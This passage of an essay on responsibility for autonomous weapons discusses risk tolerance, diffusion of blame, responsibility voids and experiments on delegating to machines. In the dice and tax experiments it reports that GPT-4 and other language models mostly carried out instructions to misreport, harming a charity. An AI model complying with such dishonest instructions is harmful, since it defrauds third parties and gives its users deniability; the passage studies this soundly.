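If officers control risks, the most important question may be which risks they are allowed to take. Simpson and Müller defend this view by comparing weapons to bridges. A bridge must be strong enough for certain loads and weather, and they call the required degree of reliability its "tolerance level". If the bridge collapses, the engineer is to blame if he put too much sand in the concrete, and a driver is to blame if he took a seven-ton truck over a five-ton limit. But nobody is to blame if a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years sweeps away a properly built bridge, because the money needed to make it stronger was better spent elsewhere.

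Armed robots would have a tolerance level too. Public authorities would have to set it, engineers would have to build to it, and commanders would have to use the robots only in the conditions for which it was set. If they all did their duty, a robot might still occasionally kill a civilian, and nobody would be to blame. Simpson and Müller accept this gap in blame, which they distinguish from a gap in responsibility. For example, a company that sells a malaria drug knowing that it will make a few patients hallucinate may owe those patients compensation, even if it was right to sell the drug. Whether armies should accept similar duties when they are not at fault is a separate question.

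The obvious objection is that patients choose to take the drug, while civilians never agree to the risk from robots. An army that replaced its soldiers with robots might also be protecting its own people at the expense of the enemy's civilians. Simpson and Müller take this seriously, using figures from the philosopher James Lenman to show why. Suppose 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so 40 are expected to die. One policy halves everyone's risk, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another leaves only 11, but does so by raising the risk for one million people fivefold, to 1 in 100,000. The policy with fewer deaths seems unfair because it makes some people less safe for the sake of others.

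Robots would be unfair in the same way if they made civilians less safe in order to spare soldiers. But if they made civilians safer too, though they helped soldiers more, nobody would be worse off. Simpson and Müller therefore set two conditions. The risk to civilians must be lower than an all-human army would pose, and it must be as low as is technologically feasible. They expect some robots to meet both, especially under water, in the air or in sparsely populated areas, and they conclude that governments should regulate these weapons instead of banning them.

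A comparison between robots and a human army must account for the number of attacks as well as the civilian deaths per attack. Suppose soldiers would carry out 1,000 attacks and kill ten civilians, while robots would kill only six per 1,000 attacks. If the robots are so cheap that the army carries out 3,000 attacks with them, they will kill 18 civilians. Simpson and Müller define the risk by the army's operations as a whole, so these robots would fail their test despite killing fewer civilians per attack. They also acknowledge that such weapons might make governments more willing to go to war.

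Their approach provides a standard for deciding when taking a risk was wrong, which Himmelreich's lacks. It does not replace responsibility, since somebody has to set the standard and answer for it. It also cannot justify a bad goal. If gas stations full of civilians are not a proper target, using a drone that reaches them more reliably does not make attacking them acceptable.

### Schwarz's objection

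The political theorist Elke Schwarz argues that autonomous weapons erode the judgement that responsibility requires. Her September 2026 essay, *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, traces the word "responsibility" to a Latin verb for making a pledge. In her view, being responsible means answering to other people, and it requires seeing everyone an attack affects as a human being and not as a data point. She thinks work on "responsible AI" has neglected this by focusing mostly on how to build responsibility into a design or make a system comply with the law, when not everything lawful is ethical. Such an elastic label therefore risks "hollowing out" ethical thought about these weapons.

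Her objection raises a problem for an account based on control alone. An officer who launches fifty weapons in a morning without thinking about who lives in the district controls the risk as much as one who spends an hour worrying about it. If armies come to value speed above all, they may end up with many officers of the first kind, who are answerable in theory but have no reasons to give. Such an officer might be able to tell a dead person's relatives only that the target was on the list and the software met its standard, which would explain very little about why the person died.

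One can reply that a person is often to blame for letting her judgement lapse, as a drunk driver is to blame for drinking. This reply works for an experienced officer who has become careless, but less well for one whose army trained her from the start to trust the system and never gave her time to think. Responsibility then passes to those who designed her training, who may have acquired their own habits in the same way. Delegation may not weaken judgement in every case, since artillery officers have attacked people they could not see for more than a century and many of them have thought hard about it. How much it does so is a question about behaviour, which a definition of responsibility cannot settle.

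Chateigner (2026), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations*, shares the worry but is more hopeful. He thinks "the conditions for responsible human judgment" can survive when armies delegate critical functions to software that nobody can inspect, if institutions protect those conditions, for example by naming the people who are accountable. Schwarz would probably answer that naming people does not make them think. But it does at least tell them in advance that others will ask for their reasons, which gives them an incentive to have reasons.

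### Vague goals

An order can be broad without being vague, as the one near Bakhmut reportedly was. "Engage threats" and the order in Himmelreich's example, to engage legitimate targets, are vague for the same reason as the order to the Orchestrator about Line Bravo.

Sparrow thinks the commander's responsibility depends on how the weapon interprets a word like "threat" in its orders. If the weapon applies a fixed rule that an engineer wrote, it is not choosing, and the commander is responsible as she would be for artillery. If it forms its own idea of a threat, he thinks it would be unfair to hold her responsible, and the army should not have used the weapon. If armies used such weapons anyway, commanders would have an incentive to give less specific orders to protect themselves from blame.

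Himmelreich's account removes most of that incentive. A vaguer order gives the officer less control over each attack, but it exposes more people to risk, and she must answer for all of that risk. Her best remaining excuse is ignorance. If the software treats a man carrying a shovel as a threat, and she had no way of finding that out, his death may be too remote from anything she could have expected for her to be responsible for it. She loses this excuse if she could have found out by asking.

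On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, a weapon given a vague goal, such as attacking threats, can easily fail to track the reasons of the officer who launches it, because it may follow an engineer's definition of a threat that differs from hers. They allow the weapon to track the engineer's reasons instead, but someone must then know both what the definition covers and what could happen where the weapon is going. In practice, this knowledge is split between the engineer, who knows the definition, and the officer, who knows the area. By Wood's distinction, the officer has offloaded the decision about who counts as a threat. The same weapon would have extended her will if she had told it to attack armoured vehicles in one square of the map.

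Vagueness is an even greater obstacle for Simpson and Müller, because it prevents testing. Engineers can measure how often a weapon mistakes a bulldozer for a tank, but not how often it is wrong about threats until somebody defines "threat". Without that error rate, nobody can tell whether the weapon is safer than a human army. A government that followed Simpson and Müller's advice would have to refuse a licence for any weapon that accepted orders about threats without an agreed definition.

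Schwarz's objection applies even when "threats" has been defined and the weapon has passed its tests, because the officer may never have read the definition. If she has to write her own definition, she must think about the people it would cover, and she may notice that some of them should not be included.

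## How responsibility is diffused among many people

In practice, an officer is one of many people who prepare a strike, though arguments about her control tend to treat her as the only one. Each of these people may be able to say truthfully that somebody else's choice mattered more.

### The people behind one strike

Suppose the weapon sent after fuel tanks strikes a heating-oil tank behind a block of flats and kills four residents. A ministry official wrote the requirement for software that could find fuel tanks from a kilometre away, and did not mention houses in it. A contractor chose the training pictures, most of which showed army depots. A test team tried the software on a military range, and noted on page 60 of its report that the range had no houses. An engineer drew up the target profile and set a low match threshold, because the requirement penalised missed tanks. A staff officer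 marked the search area and left the flats inside it, assuming that the software could distinguish a depot tank from a domestic one. The commander ordered the launch and an operator carried it out. A second operator watched the video feed and had eight seconds to abort the strike.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. Because many officials contribute to a government's decisions, he wrote in 1980, "it is difficult even in principle to identify who is morally responsible" (quoted in Braham and van Hees, *Voids or Fragmentation*).

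Ten people who plan a murder together are each fully to blame for it, but responsibility is diffused when each person's contribution is small or replaceable. The contractor supplied one batch of pictures among many, and if the engineer had resigned, a colleague would probably have set the same threshold. Responsibility is also diffused when knowledge is split. The testers knew that nobody had tried the software near houses, and the staff officer knew where the flats were, but nobody knew both. Trust makes this worse, because the staff officer relied on the testers to have found any such weakness, while the testers relied on him to keep the weapon away from places unlike their range.

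Finally, nobody had the job of checking the whole. This probably matters most, because someone with that job could have asked the testers about houses and the staff officer about flats. Being replaceable is a much weaker excuse, since a hired killer can't defend himself by saying that someone else would have taken the money. People may also feel less responsible when many others are involved, but that is a psychological question.

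### A score for each person

The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a way to measure how far an outcome depended on one person's choice:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before that person's choice decided the outcome. Someone whose choice was not a cause scores zero. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, any of the six majority voters could have reversed the result alone, so k is 0 and each scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before one vote became decisive, so k is 5 and each voter scores 1/6.

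Now suppose that three reviewers vote on whether the army may use the weapon, and all three approve it. Their scores depend on the rule:

| Rule | k | Each reviewer's score | Could one reviewer have blocked it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three must approve | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Two approvals are enough | 1 | 1/2 | No |
| One approval is enough | 2 | 1/3 | No |

Each reviewer did the same thing in every row. When two approvals are enough and only two reviewers approve, each scores 1, but if the third also approves, all three score 1/2. Chockler and Halpern point out that engineers often want low scores, because a system with no critical component keeps working when one part fails. In a weapons review, however, this redundancy can leave a reviewer who notices a flaw unable to stop the weapon. An army that adds reviewers to make its decisions safer should therefore give each of them a veto,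 although one overcautious reviewer could then block a good weapon.

Three reviewers who each hold a veto score 1 apiece, for a total of three, so the scores are not shares of a fixed amount of blame. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) also stresses that the score assumes all the facts are known, including the votes and the voting rule. The score does not account for what the reviewers themselves knew.

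Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate "degree of blame", which is a person's average degree of responsibility across the situations she thought possible before she acted, weighted by how likely she thought each one was. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, knowing that only one rifle holds live bullets but not which one. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

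Suppose a reviewer with a veto expects her colleagues to approve and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the weapon will kill residents. Her degree of blame is 0.1. If reading page 60 would have raised her estimate to 40 percent, her degree of blame is 0.4 when calculated from the beliefs she should have had. Chockler and Halpern allow either calculation and note that a lawyer might argue for the second. The formula does not determine whether she had a duty to read page 60.

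The measure also leaves out people's roles. The commander and the operator who launched the weapon may both score 1 if either could have prevented the launch by refusing, but it was the commander's job to ask what else was in the district. Chockler and Halpern deliberately exclude intentions and the alternatives a person had, and accept that a moral judgment needs both.

The formula also doesn't settle the engineer's excuse that a colleague would have set the same threshold. In another of their examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it just before Billy's would have. Suzy scores 1 if the model allows that Billy's accurate throw might have missed, and 1/2 if it does not. Someone must decide how to model the case before calculating anything, and that decision can be as disputable as the blame.

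### Responsibility voids

The philosophers Braham and van Hees ask when nobody is responsible for an outcome. On their account, a person is responsible for an outcome if she could act autonomously, her conduct helped to cause it, and she had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to it. A "responsibility void" occurs when people's combined actions produce an outcome for which none of them meets these conditions. For example, two friends agree to meet but forget to say where. Each goes to one of two equally likely places, and they miss each other. Neither could have chosen a place with a better chance of success.

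By this standard, all three reviewers are responsible for approving the weapon under every rule in the table, because each could have voted against it. A void is more likely between the testers and the staff officer. If each had good reason to believe that the other had dealt with the danger to houses, neither may have had any reason to act differently. Braham and van Hees accept that justified but false beliefs can create voids. They consider this unlikely in committees but are not convinced that it is unlikely elsewhere. People who prepare a weapon over several years and never meet work in conditions very unlike a committee's.

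Committees can produce a stranger result if they vote on separate questions. Suppose the rules require approval of a strike whenever a majority finds the software accurate enough, the area clear enough and the target valuable enough:

| Reviewer | Software accurate? | Area clear? | Target valuable? | Own view of the strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | Against |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | Against |
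| C | No | Yes | Yes | Against |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | The rules require approval |

In what philosophers call the discursive dilemma, a strike can go ahead even though all three reviewers oppose it. Da Silva explains in *Responsibility Gaps* (2024) that each voter can point to their consistent votes as evidence that they were not responsible for the outcome. Duijf and Van De Putte report in *The problem of no hands* that philosophers disagree about whether such cases really leave no individual responsible.

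Braham and van Hees think they are not, because any voter could have blocked the outcome by voting insincerely. Reviewer A, for instance, could have voted that the software was inaccurate. That is a poor remedy in a weapons review, which depends on honest reports about the software. A final vote on the whole strike would let the reviewers reject it without lying. Whoever left that vote out of the procedure should have to explain why, and the reviewers should have to explain why they didn't object when they saw the result.

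Braham and van Hees prove that unless one person can dictate the result, no procedure can guarantee both that somebody is always responsible and that everyone responsible answers for the same features of the outcome. They would rather give up the second guarantee and let different people answer for different features. The staff officer might answer for sending the weapon among blocks of flats, and the engineer for the low threshold. This seems right for a strike, since the two men did different things. But investigators must then compare different kinds of fault, and Braham and van Hees warn that anyone who wants to avoid blame can dispute the comparison.

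### Who could have stopped it

Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, use a stricter test: a person is responsible only if, at some point, she could have prevented the outcome whatever everyone else did. They apply it to the American Minuteman II nuclear missile. After the president orders a launch, two officers must turn keys at the same moment, and the keys are twelve feet apart so that one officer cannot turn both. All three people are responsible for a launch, because any of them could have prevented it. But nobody is responsible if the missiles stay in their silos, because no one alone could have guaranteed a launch.

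The rule therefore works well when the feared harm is a launch. But suppose an army also required two supervisors to press the abort button together, so that no operator could cancel an attack by mistake. Neither supervisor could stop the attack alone, so neither would be responsible under this test for letting it continue. The commander would still be responsible, because she could have refused to order the attack.

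Naumov and Tao prove that a procedure leaves no responsibility gap for any outcome only if every path through it reaches a point where one person alone can decide either way. They call this an "elected dictatorship". In one example, a dean avoids an unpopular decision by passing it to a committee of three, which votes by secret majority ballot, so no member can determine the result alone. The dean is responsible whatever the committee decides, because she could have made the decision herself. Likewise, a commander who has the authority to approve or reject a strike is responsible if she hands the decision to a review board.

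In a companion paper, *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025), Naumov and Tao consider the opposite problem, in which several people are responsible for the same outcome and can each blame the others. They prove that if people decide in turn and know all the earlier choices, the only way to prevent this is again to leave the final decision to one person. They count a system of vetoes as diffusion, although Chockler and Halpern would give everyone who could have used a veto the full score. For weapons, vetoes still seem better than majority voting. People who blame each other make an investigation harder, but under majority voting it may be that no single person could have stopped the strike.

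The order in which people decide also affects whether individuals can be held responsible. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) describes three factories that each choose a lake in which to dump a pollutant. Having them choose simultaneously, without knowing each other's choices, is "probably the worst option" for making individuals responsible. If they choose in turn, the last one may see that its choice will decide the outcome, although some sequences still leave a responsibility gap. Reviewers who sign separate forms on the same day are in a similar position to factories that choose simultaneously. An army could instead let the last reviewer read what the others found.

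All of this assumes that people know how to use their power. Naumov and Tao give the example of Bob, who draws one of two straws without knowing which is short. He could have drawn the other, but it would be unfair to hold him responsible for the result. The staff officer can make a similar plea if he had no way to learn about page 60, but the commander cannot, because she knew she could avoid any harm from the weapon by not launching it.

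### Blaming the nearest operator

When responsibility is spread thinly among designers and planners, the public may still want someone to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that the public often blames the nearest operator. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", a person with limited control takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

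Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing, when the reactor was actually losing water. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and the reading operators used instead was misleading. Managers had also ignored a recurring fault in the filters. In early headlines, the press nevertheless blamed "human error", meaning the operators' errors and not those of the control room's designers.

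The rules for approving a machine can have the same effect. In 2009 an Air France airliner crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, and the autopilot had handed control to the pilots, who reacted wrongly and stalled the aircraft. Elish explains that regulators consider an autopilot to be working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. By that standard, only the pilots could have failed. An army could create the same problem by approving a weapon on the condition that an operator has eight seconds to abort. Every wrong strike would then officially be the operator's mistake, even if eight seconds was always too short.

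Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the manufacturer was blamed. The technicians had no sign of the fault except the patients' pain, and the public learned of the accidents only after months of inquiries had traced the fault to the software. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form soon after a highly publicised accident, especially if the operator could see that something was wrong and the machine did what its designers intended. The strike on the flats fits this description closely, because it would make the news at once, the second operator was watching, and the weapon found a fuel tank as intended.

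Elish's cases are civilian, and she studies how the American press and public assign blame, not how courts do. The operators had made mistakes, so her complaint is that they received too much of the blame. In Zaporizhzhia there was no supervisor to blame, and headline writers pointed to the drone instead.

### Who is left to answer

Schulzke (2013) replies to Sparrow in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, arguing that armies already have a system for distributing responsibility. The chain of command gives each level its own decisions and limits what the level below may do. If an autonomous weapon operates within that system, responsibility for its actions falls on its creators and on the military and civilian superiors who used it. Identifiable people then answer for the search area and the launch, because each order comes from a particular person in the chain. The system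 is less helpful with the training pictures, because the contractor's employees are outside the chain of command. Whether their company is liable is a legal question.

Kevin Schieman makes a fuller case in *The Soldier's Share*, using the crimes of Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq. Green and other soldiers raped and murdered a fourteen-year-old girl, and Green shot her parents and her six-year-old sister. He had already told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis, but his superiors kept him on duty. Schieman argues that they were to blame for keeping him there, and that this did not reduce Green's own blame. Similarly, a commander is to blame if she sends out a weapon despite good reason to doubt that it can tell civilians from combatants.

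The comparison works for known defects but is weaker for the strike on the flats, because Green's superiors had heard the warnings themselves, whereas the commander may never have received page 60. Schieman accepts that new weapons will demand more foresight and competence from their users. But if the army tells a commander to understand her weapon without giving her the test report, she replaces the operator as the moral crumple zone.

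The philosopher Seumas Miller thinks responsibility can be joint. In *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)* (2025), he describes a soldier who reports a man apparently burying a bomb. Analysts confirm the report from drone video, their commander gives the order, and an operator fires. In a longer article, Miller (2025) explains that each of them acts believing that together they will achieve a shared end. Each is therefore responsible for his or her own part and, jointly with the others, for the man's death, so none of them can claim to have caused only a share of it.

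This answers the excuse that each person contributed only a little better than the chain of command does, and it holds several identifiable people responsible for the whole strike. But it fits a drone crew more easily than it fits everyone who helped build the weapon. The operator and the analyst each act because they expect the other to act. The person who chose pictures of army depots three years earlier may have known nothing of this war, let alone this strike. Miller says that designers and manufacturers share responsibility if they knew the weapon was dangerously unpredictable. That seems right, but it depends on what each of them knew, and part of the problem was that knowledge was divided among many people.

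Miller proposes designing roles so that someone has a duty to know. An army could, for example, make the staff officer and a member of the test team jointly responsible for confirming that the weapon suits the area. Neither could then rely on the other's check without asking about it. Miller also rejects weapons that nobody can override once launched, so he would not accept the Zaporizhzhia drone just because he could say who was responsible for it.

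Some philosophers go further and hold the unit itself responsible. They argue that a group can count as an agent if it has a settled way of making decisions that lets it respond to moral reasons, even when no single member controls the result. Members who took part in the decision would then share the consequences, while a clerk elsewhere in the unit would not. The weapon might also count as part of the group, although nobody could blame it individually. Braham and van Hees acknowledge that this approach might fill some responsibility voids but set it aside because their study concerns individuals.

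A unit can apologise, compensate the families and change how it approves strikes, which is worth having when no individual did anything seriously wrong. But this may not give the families an answer. The ministry official, the contractor and the staff officer never made a decision together, so the group that prepared the strike may be too loose to count as an agent. If the families ask the unit why the weapon was searching among flats, an officer will have to reply for it, and she can give the real reasons only if somebody considered the flats before the launch. If nobody did, she can at least find out whose job it was, or who decided not to assign it to anyone.

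## How people behave when they set goals instead of giving orders

An officer may word a goal loosely because she has not thought about whom it will harm, or because she has and would rather not put it in writing. A goal such as clearing a district of threats can lead to a strike on a building she would never have named as a target. The best evidence on whether people use vague instructions this way comes from a dice game.

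### Three ways to instruct a machine

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) used a standard test of honesty. Every participant saw the same ten die rolls on a screen, reported each result, and earned one cent for every point reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents, and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

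In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 Americans to four groups. One group reported their die rolls themselves. The other three groups each used a different method to instruct a simple program to report for them.

| Method | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Reported each roll | 95% |
| Rules | Stated which number the program should report for each face of the die | About 75% |
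| Examples | Chose one of three sets of past reports to train the program: honest, partly inflated, or all sixes | About 50% |
| Goal | Set a seven-step dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In the second study, with 801 people, participants in the last three groups could report the rolls themselves instead of delegating. About half delegated, and those who did were honest at almost the same rates as in the first study. The odds of cheating were about 13 times as high with examples or the dial as with self-reporting or rules in the first study, and 20 times as high in the second.

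The dial increased cheating, but the drop in honesty from 95 to 15 percent probably exaggerates how much. Köbis and colleagues counted only one of the dial's seven settings as honest, so people who set it at random would have been "honest" 14 percent of the time. Someone who moved it a single step towards profit counted as a partial cheat, for a gain of about four cents if the steps were evenly spaced. However, the participants were not setting it at random. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a third to a half of those who cheated with the dial did so to the fullest extent. That is at least a quarter of the group, compared with the one in seven expected by chance. The main findings also held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of sorting people into categories.

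### Wanting a result without naming the wrong

Köbis and colleagues think people pass up profitable lies partly because they do not want to seem dishonest to themselves or others. A participant who wants more money and has to set rules must write one telling the program to report a one as a six. If she uses the dial instead, she only has to say that she cares about profit, and the program works out which rolls to misreport. This gives her plausible deniability, because she never has to state the lie and can give an innocent account of her instruction to herself and others.

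Vagueness could explain the difference between rules and the dial, but it cannot explain why honesty also fell from 95 to 75 percent when people wrote explicit rules, because those rules spelled out the lie. The researchers had not expected this drop. Delegating may itself make cheating easier, or people may find it easier to decide on ten reports at once than to lie ten times.

The researchers had also predicted that more people would delegate when they could do it vaguely, but about half delegated whatever the method. People seem to have used the cover of vague instructions when they had it, without seeking it out. Their answers to questions at the end about guilt and other feelings showed no clear pattern either. Köbis and colleagues therefore inferred the mechanism from what people did, and have no direct measurement of it.

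Another experiment supports the idea that a machine can provide moral cover. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, participants decided how much money to give to someone else and could choose to involve an AI in the decision. Those who involved it gave significantly less. People with a generous disposition were more likely to involve it than selfish people, who have less need of an excuse, so the lower giving did not come from selfish people choosing the AI more often.

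### Orders in ordinary language

Köbis and colleagues then asked 390 participants in the die-roll task to write two instructions in their own words, one for a human agent and one for a language model. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes a participant who told the agent to do what it thought was right, but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

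Participants asked for some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions, judging by the reports they said they wanted. That is close to the rate with explicit rules and far below the rate with the dial. They asked for cheating about as often from human agents as from machines. In a second task, 695 people reported their earnings for a 35 percent tax that went to the Red Cross. Here they asked for slightly more cheating from machines. On average, they wanted machines to declare 83 percent of their income and human agents to declare 85 percent.

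Independent readers judged 40 percent of the die-roll instructions to be requests for cheating, while the writers put the figure at 25 percent. Some writers may have hinted at cheating and then denied it. The readers may also have been too suspicious, since a language model classified only 26 percent of the same texts that way.

People who could have been vague in words mostly did not use the opportunity to cheat, which is mildly reassuring for weapons that take orders by voice, such as those the Pentagon's Orchestrator would direct. The dial is more like the match threshold in a target profile, because an officer who lowers the threshold to "find more targets" never has to say how many wrong buildings she is willing to hit.

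People and machines differed most in how they responded to dishonest instructions. The researchers recruited 975 people to act as agents in the die-roll task and paid them a bonus for doing what the instructions intended. When the instructions called for full cheating, 42 percent of the human agents complied, compared with 93 percent of the responses from the language model GPT-4, according to the Max Planck Institute. In the tax task, the figures were 26 and 61 percent. Three other models also mostly complied. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the instructions reduced cheating the most. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones.

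In the tax task, the human agents and the machine refused outright equally often. When told to declare no income, both declared all of it in 35 percent of cases. But the humans declared part of it in another 39 percent, compared with only 4 percent for the machine. A lieutenant who dislikes an order can likewise carry it out half-heartedly, and his commander may rely on that without admitting it. If she gives the same order to software, the software may carry it out in full.

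People can also delegate by choosing an agent for its record. In a further experiment, Köbis and colleagues showed participants how agents had reported past die rolls and let them choose an agent. Participants preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. A commander who chooses the weapon that has destroyed the most tanks, without asking what else it hit, may be doing something similar.

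### Feeling in control

If vague goals make wrongdoing easier, one reason may be that people feel less responsible for what follows. Psychologists measure this by asking people how responsible they feel and by asking them to estimate the time between an action and its result. People usually judge the interval to be shorter when they acted voluntarily, an effect called intentional binding. Researchers therefore treat a longer estimate as a sign of a weaker sense of agency, the feeling of having caused the result.

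*Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) tested 13 people on a flight simulator. The participants had to steer around other aircraft at four levels of automation. At the first level, they chose a new heading, entered it and pressed a button to engage it. At each later level, the computer took over one more of these tasks, in that order. With each task it took over, people gave longer time estimates and said they had contributed less. The level of automation accounted for 69 percent of the variation in time estimates and 79 percent in ratings of contribution, after setting aside other sources of variation (partial eta squared of 0.69 and 0.79).

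At three of the four levels, participants pressed the final button themselves, but they felt less control as the computer did more of the earlier work. An officer who presses a launch button after software has planned the attack might feel the same. However, the sample was tiny, no participant had particular expertise in flying, and automation did not affect the time estimates at the shortest delay.

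Giving orders to a person can weaken the sense of agency too. In *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) recruited 36 women in groups of three, who took turns as commander, agent and victim. The agent could earn five euro cents by giving the victim a painful electric shock. Sometimes she chose freely, and sometimes the commander told her what to do. Women who chose and acted for themselves estimated the interval at 437 milliseconds on average. Commanders estimated it at 477, about the same as when they watched someone else choose (475). The difference between acting and commanding was fairly small by the usual standard (Cohen's d of 0.39, or 0.39 standard deviations).

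Yet the commanders rated their responsibility at 82 percent, not significantly below the 89 percent they gave when acting freely. The researchers suspect that commanders knew they ought to feel responsible and answered accordingly. The time estimates may also partly reflect the fact that commanders did not make the finger movement themselves, which would make the estimates a poor measure of how responsible they felt. Commanders ordered slightly more shocks than free agents gave in this experiment (32 against 29 out of 60) but fewer in a second one (31 against 36), so giving orders did not consistently make people crueller.

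Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022), in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, replaced the human agent who pressed the button to deliver shocks with a machine. Their 48 participants felt more responsible when commanding the machine (86 percent) than when commanding a person (76 percent, d = 0.47), and least responsible when passing on the experimenter's order (56 percent). They ordered the same number of shocks from the machine as from the person, about 23 out of 60.

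This result can be reconciled with the dice experiments. Using a machine made people feel more responsible, but they told it explicitly whether to shock, and it chose nothing. A person can share the blame with another person more easily than with a device that presses a button. Together, the experiments suggest that people's scruples weaken when a machine fills in the details of an instruction, but not necessarily when it carries out a fully specified act. The more responsible participants felt, the fewer shocks they ordered (a correlation of −0.39). This is consistent with feeling responsible having restrained them, but does not prove it.

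### Simulated strikes

Salatino and colleagues have run several experiments at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels in which cadets play drone operators. In the pilot study, *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023), 31 cadets decided whether to attack an enemy when doing so might kill allied soldiers nearby. On a scale from −100 to 100, their sense of responsibility averaged 84 with a basic display, 72 when the system also showed the level of risk, and 59 when it recommended a decision. The cadets pressed the same keys in every case. The added risk information and recommendations had no statistically significant effect on their time estimates or how often they attacked.

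A later experiment, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), gave cadets advice from an aggressive system and from a cautious one. The advice did influence their choices in the morally difficult cases, and they felt less responsible with either system than with none.

Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, added a deadline and a risk to civilians. The 36 cadets and officers rated their responsibility at 69 with AI advice and 75 without it (partial eta squared of 0.25). They rated it at 71 when they had four seconds to decide and 73 when they had fifteen (partial eta squared of 0.18). These differences are consistent but small on a 200-point scale. The researchers reported no effect of advice or deadline on how often people attacked.

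Advice can also sway people who have known their adviser for months. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American military cadets work for three months with an adviser, either a humanoid robot or a human. Some cadets changed their answer to a moral dilemma after the adviser made a recommendation. When the adviser then recommended putting civilians' protection first, most of those cadets changed their answer again, often back to the original.

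These experiments use soldiers and simulated deaths, so they are more relevant to war than experiments with dice. But in the Brussels studies, participants decided on each attack themselves, with a machine's advice. None of the participants set a goal and left software to choose the target. The studies are evidence that people feel less responsible as a machine does more of the analysis, and weaker evidence that they then accept more harm. The time estimates add little because they do not reliably correlate with what people report. In research described in PsyPost's *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows*, people working with a virtual partner said they felt less in control, while their time estimates indicated a stronger sense of agency.

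### Whom observers blame

A commander who hopes to avoid blame also needs other people to accept her account. Their intuitions can matter in court, because legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense, as *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) points out. Salatino and colleagues cite several studies from 2021 and 2022 indicating that people attribute moral responsibility to machines and may be willing to blame them. If observers think a machine can be guilty, a commander can try to shift the blame to it.

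*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* applied this question to Sparrow's example of the surrendering soldiers. The researchers gave 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany a version of the story. In it, a General Smith sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory, but its pilot bombs a column of soldiers who have surrendered. Some participants read that the pilot was an experienced human named Woods. The rest read that it was an AI system called EMEX2, "fully capable of taking its own decisions".

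The story is a good test of how far a machine's apparent independence shields the person who sent it from blame. It is less informative about vague goals, because the general gives a clear order and the pilot departs from it. Observers might judge the general differently if he had told EMEX2 to attack anything useful to the enemy and the column had fit that description. The dice experiments suggest that some people would not be fooled by such an order, since independent readers detected more dishonesty in the instructions than the writers admitted.

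### From dice to weapons

An officer with a weapon is in a very different position from a participant in the dice task. A participant could gain at most 25 cents by lying and harmed nobody she could picture. Many people who would misreport a die would refuse to risk a stranger's life, so the percentages cannot be applied to officers. The participants were also members of the public working online, with no superior and no career at stake. An officer has legal training, colleagues who see her orders, and often a log that investigators can read. The participants who cheated wanted the result they avoided naming, whereas an officer usually gains nothing herself from a civilian's death.

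Some of these differences may make matters worse. A participant who cheats has to admit at some level that she is doing it for a few cents, whereas an officer can tell herself, sometimes correctly, that she is protecting her soldiers or shortening the war. A superior who demands results can add to the temptation. The chain of command can also make an officer feel less responsible, since people felt least responsible when they passed on somebody else's order. An officer who receives a vague goal from above and enters it into a machine is partly doing the same.

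In both cases, the instruction can cover a harm without naming it. Someone who tells a program to "maximize profit" can truthfully say afterwards that she never asked it to lie, just as an officer who tells a weapon to "engage threats" can say she never asked it to attack the man with the shovel. An important difference is that the people who set the dial could easily guess what the program would do, whereas an officer may honestly not know what her software counts as a threat. Investigators would find it hard to distinguish her from an officer who deliberately avoided finding out.

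The operators in Zaporizhzhia sent the drone to a particular gas station, so they do not seem to have relied on vagueness. The dice experiments apply better to an order such as "disrupt fuel supplies in the city", which could send the same drone to the same place without anyone naming a gas station.

Deniability does not make an officer less responsible, whether it convinces other people or only the officer, because chosen ignorance is no excuse. The experiments give reason to expect ordinary people to choose ignorance, even if they do not set out to do wrong. It is plausible that setting goals makes officers accept more risk to civilians, but nobody has shown it.

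### The experiment that would settle it

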